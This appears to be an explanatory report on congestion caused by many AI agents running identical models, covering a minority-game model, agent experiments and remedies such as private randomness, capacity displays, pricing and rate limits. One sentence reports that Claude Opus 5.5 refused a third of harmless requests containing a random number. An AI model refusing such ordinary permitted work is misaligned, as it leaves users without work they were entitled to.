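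Suppose that a share f of the players use a better model and the rest use a weaker one. The weaker model has a slight habit that the better one can exploit: it chooses one side, say A, with probability ½ + e. The better model detects this and chooses B with probability q. For each player in the whole population, the weaker group adds 2e(1 − f) to A's lead, and the better group takes away (2q − 1)f. The two sides are equally crowded when these amounts match:

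2e(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, so f* = 2e/(2e + 2q − 1).

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The better model's advantage vanishes once a quarter of the players use it. Here are the average results for about 100 players:

| Players with the better model | Choosing A | Choosing B | Better model wins | Weaker model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | 80% | 40% |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | about 50% | about 50% |
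| 50 | 40 | 60 | 20% | 60% |

With 50 users, the better model still predicts the weaker model's usual choice correctly, but its own users now cause the crowding. A more accurate model reaches this point with fewer users. If q rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 20%.

The reversal happens only if users of the better model ignore one another. If the 50 users split perfectly between the sides, they would win 60% of the time. They could come close to this without communicating if each sometimes replaced the model's choice with a fair coin toss. At a share of 50%, each would have to toss the coin slightly more than two-thirds of the time. At a share of 90%, each would have to toss it 96% of the time, so users would have almost no reason to pay for the model.

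No fixed rate of coin-tossing works at every share. A rate of two-thirds would only move the reversal from a 25% share to a 50% share, and it would reduce a lone user's win rate from 80% to 60%. Users therefore have a reason to differ once the better model is popular enough, but they need to know how popular it is among the agents they are competing with. Users usually don't know this, though a developer may know roughly how many copies it has sold.

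### The 11-agent pilot

Chong and colleagues tried the game with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every agent saw which side had won the last three rounds. In half the conditions, each agent also received a private random number that it could use or ignore. The table shows Pro's advantage in points per round, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. It also shows the variance of the vote, which would be 1 if every agent tossed a fair coin.

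| Pro agents out of 11 | Advantage without number | Advantage with number | Variance without number | Variance with number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3 | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.24 | 1.60 | 1.06 |

Without the number, Pro's small advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, and six Pro agents did clearly worse than the five weaker ones. The formula predicted 14% from the models' separately measured habits, but with so little data the prediction could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%. The reversal also doesn't prove that Pro was responding to the weaker model's habit, because any six agents that follow the same rule form a majority of the 11.

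Private numbers did not restore the advantage. One reason may be that the agents hardly used them. The obvious way to use the number as a coin toss is to choose A if it is below one half, but only 58% of Pro's choices matched this rule, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

For the owner of a shared resource, the variance in demand matters more than who wins. With six Pro agents, the private random number lowered the variance by a third, almost to that of independent coin tosses. Private randomness may steady demand even if it gives no advantage to the users who adopt it. The evidence is thin. The six-agent comparison rests on one run with the number and two without, and with three Pro agents the variance rose slightly.

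### Private numbers in the two-server study

There is stronger evidence from the test in which nine agents learned that server A had recovered, with room for six jobs at A and two at B. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for. These are the average numbers of jobs completed, out of a possible eight:

| Model | No number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|
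| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Adding a number to requests spreads demand with some models but not others, so a developer can't assume it will work with one model because it worked with another. With the number added, Sol and Gemini came close to 7.40, the best average for independent choices, but Luna and Haiku still sent nearly every request to A. In a related test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the requests that contained a number.

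The agents in this test had a selfish reason to differ, since each was told only to finish its own job. If the other eight all chose A, an agent that joined them had a 6/9 chance of success, whereas B was certain to accept it. Agents that all acted in their own best interest would have chosen A 81% of the time and completed 7.29 jobs on average, which is nearly the efficient result. Haiku's copies never differed. In other settings, even a perfectly rational user would do nothing to spread the load, because someone else would get most of the benefit. A trucking company, for example, would pay to spread its trucks across the lane, while the road agency would collect most of the savings.

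Explicit rules helped some models but not others. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and let the others choose freely. Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents left to choose also picked B. When the researchers also told the other agents to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, while Luna did no better than under the first rule. Sol and Haiku still fell short of eight because the number of agents with numbers below 0.22 varied from group to group.

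Writing such a rule in ordinary code would avoid relying on the model to follow it, and drawing a random number takes almost no computation. Keeping the rule correct would take more effort. If server B went down, a fixed rule would keep sending it about a fifth of all requests until someone changed the rule. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that assigns jobs one at a time and tracks the room left on each server. This could in principle complete all eight jobs, but nobody has tested it in this setting. The coordinator would also need access to every agent's jobs, which is easier to arrange inside one company than between rivals.

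### Showing how much room is left

In the freight market, the most effective change was showing agents each carrier's remaining capacity for the day. With this display, the top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 46% to 29%. First-day requests went from being as concentrated as an even split among about three carriers to being as concentrated as an even split among about nine.

With the display, shippers' average surplus (what a delivery is worth to them minus what they pay) rose from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit shipped, after counting the cost of loads left behind. The display raised surplus mostly by preventing failed deliveries and partly by keeping prices down. In one run with the display, shippers that put reliability first were paying 1.09 by the end of the month, compared with 1.48 in one run without it.

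The total surplus of shippers and carriers rose by less, from 0.63 to 0.76. By subtraction, the carriers' surplus fell from roughly 0.44 to 0.35. Adding the display would cost a platform very little, but popular carriers might object to losing the high prices that crowding brings them.

The display also worked under favourable conditions. The platform updated it during the day, so agents that chose later saw how much room earlier agents had taken. This gave the agents different information as well as better information, whereas in the two-road game they all read the same day-old report at once. Ezaki and colleagues did not test a delayed capacity display, but Mitzenmacher's work on old information suggests that a display could itself cause a rush if many agents read it before the platform updated it. The platform would prevent this by reserving a place for each agent as soon as it chose,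 but would then need a way to handle reserved places that agents never used.

The platform could also show each agent a shorter, randomly chosen list. With GPT, the top three carriers received 26% to 31% of first choices when lists had ten carriers or fewer, and 43% when they had all 20. The operator supplies this private randomness, so it doesn't require the model to randomize its own choices. Agents can't all choose a carrier that many of them can't see. A shipper may not see the carrier that would suit it best, but the benefit of less crowding was larger in these simulations, where shippers' surplus was higher with short lists for all three models.

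### Prices that follow demand and prices that follow the clock

Higher prices at busy times give every agent a reason to go elsewhere, whatever model it runs on. In the freight market, each carrier changed its price daily by a tenth of the percentage gap between demand and its capacity. For example, a carrier that received requests for three times what it could carry raised its price by 20%. In one run, the carrier that was most popular on the first day went from 74% of first choices to about 12%.

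Loads spread out mainly because full carriers turned them away. Prices played a smaller part. When they responded only a fifth as strongly, the favourite carrier lost its share more slowly but ended the month in nearly the same position. The adjustment raised average prices from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' surplus.

Prices that change at fixed times can create a new peak. Many electricity companies charge less at night to encourage people to charge their cars then. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) describes research in South Australia, where timers started charging at about 1 a.m., when the cheap period began. A fleet of 1,000 cars reached a peak of 3,688 kilowatts, compared with 871 when electricity cost the same all day and drivers plugged in as they got home. Drivers get home at different times, and the cheap period removed that variety. In a related simulation with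 an electric car in every home, the timers overloaded 34 of the network's 56 transformers, compared with five under the flat price. Staggered starting times avoided the overloads. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) reports that a cheap period starting at midnight produced sharper and sometimes higher peaks than having no special price.

AI companies have also begun to vary their prices by time of day. In August 2026, DeepSeek set its off-peak prices at half its peak prices, according to TechNode. Its peak hours run from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, with a two-hour break at noon. Fortune (2026) put the new peak price at more than four times the old price, so even off-peak use became more expensive. The general increase should reduce total demand, and the discount should move some of it to quieter hours. But a thousand agents told to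 save money could all start work at 6 p.m. A price that fell gradually, or at a different time for each customer, would avoid that but be harder for customers to plan around.

British law deals with the same problem by requiring randomness. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require car chargers to come with default charging hours outside the busy periods and normally to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds. Chargers must also be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds, and it must be possible to change the maximum remotely. A random delay lowers the peak much only if it is long compared with the time each user occupies the resource. If cars charge for three hours, a random delay of up to ten minutes makes demand rise more gradually but hardly lowers the peak, because after ten minutes they are all charging at once. The same delay would be ample for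 10,000 short requests to a website, which would arrive at about 17 a second.

### Charging agents for each request

A flat charge per request addresses the number of requests rather than their timing. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, is building a system for such charges. Its *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* describes a system in which site owners write rules that determine which visitors pay and for what, with payments as small as a fraction of a cent. By August 2026, a few companies were using it to charge agents, and other sellers in the United States could apply to join a closed test.

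Even a tiny price per request can discourage wasteful tactics. In Anthropic's experiment with limited bandwidth, agents sent 2.4 million requests in one run. At a tenth of a cent each, these would have cost $2,400, while a person opening 50 pages in a day would pay five cents. But the price would not stop agents that each have one valuable request from all making it at nine o'clock. It could also exclude researchers, small developers and anyone whose software cannot make payments. The people who run a free encyclopedia also have reasons beyond money not to charge readers.

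Heavy users can also pay as a group. In September 2026, large companies pledged in OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) to help fund the public registries from which programmers download shared software components. *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source software security, considers existing funding inadequate because infrastructure and security costs are rising. The money can buy capacity, but a company whose contribution didn't depend on its use would have no new reason to send fewer requests.

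### Rate limits, queues and more capacity

A rate limit caps how many requests each client can send in a period. It stops one agent from flooding a server, but it can't prevent many agents within the limit from sending requests at the same time. Suppose a server can handle 6,000 requests a minute. If 10,000 agents may each send one request a minute, they can all stay within the limit and still overload the server. If the limit resets for everyone on the hour, it can also cause blocked agents to return at the same moment.

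Users' agents stop working when they reach usage limits. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic's struggle to meet developers' demand had led to aggressive caps and a shift to charging by use. One measure lowered limits for some Claude Code users at peak hours. In May 2026 the company removed that reduction and raised several other limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes these changes to new computing capacity. The SpaceX deal alone provided more than 300 megawatts. Added capacity relieves strain from both identical behavior and high volume, but few operators can buy it on this scale, and a resource built for the highest peak is partly idle the rest of the time.

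A queue lets agents behave alike without losing their requests. If 10,000 requests arrive at once and the server works through 100 a second, the last one waits 100 seconds and the average one about 50. That delay is harmless for a daily check of a website, but the wait itself was the harm for the San Francisco dispatchers on hold with Waymo during the blackout. A queue also works only if demand eventually falls below capacity and waiting clients don't keep resending their requests.

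### Who would have to act

Developers are best placed to add private randomness, because one update reaches every copy. Anthropic already does this for scheduled tasks that would otherwise crowd its own servers. When the copies crowd someone else's website, however, little of the harm falls on the developer, and adding randomness may delay its users by a few seconds. The British charger rules show that a government can require the change anyway, at least for products sold in its own market.

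Users can choose a less popular model or move a task away from nine o'clock, often without any disadvantage to themselves. However, they rarely know what other users have chosen, and if they all move to the same quiet hour, that hour becomes busy.

Operators see the total demand and suffer when it exceeds capacity. They can also shorten lists, display free capacity, raise prices or set limits without waiting for every developer to agree. But they struggle to tell clients apart. Wikimedia could not identify the senders of about a third of the requests to its APIs, and one company can avoid a per-client limit by appearing to be a thousand clients. Cloudflare has announced an identity tool that would let shops confirm that an agent is acting for a particular customer (Roberts, 2026, *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*). If websites relied on such identities,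 they could enforce limits more fairly, but people would lose some ability to browse anonymously through an agent.
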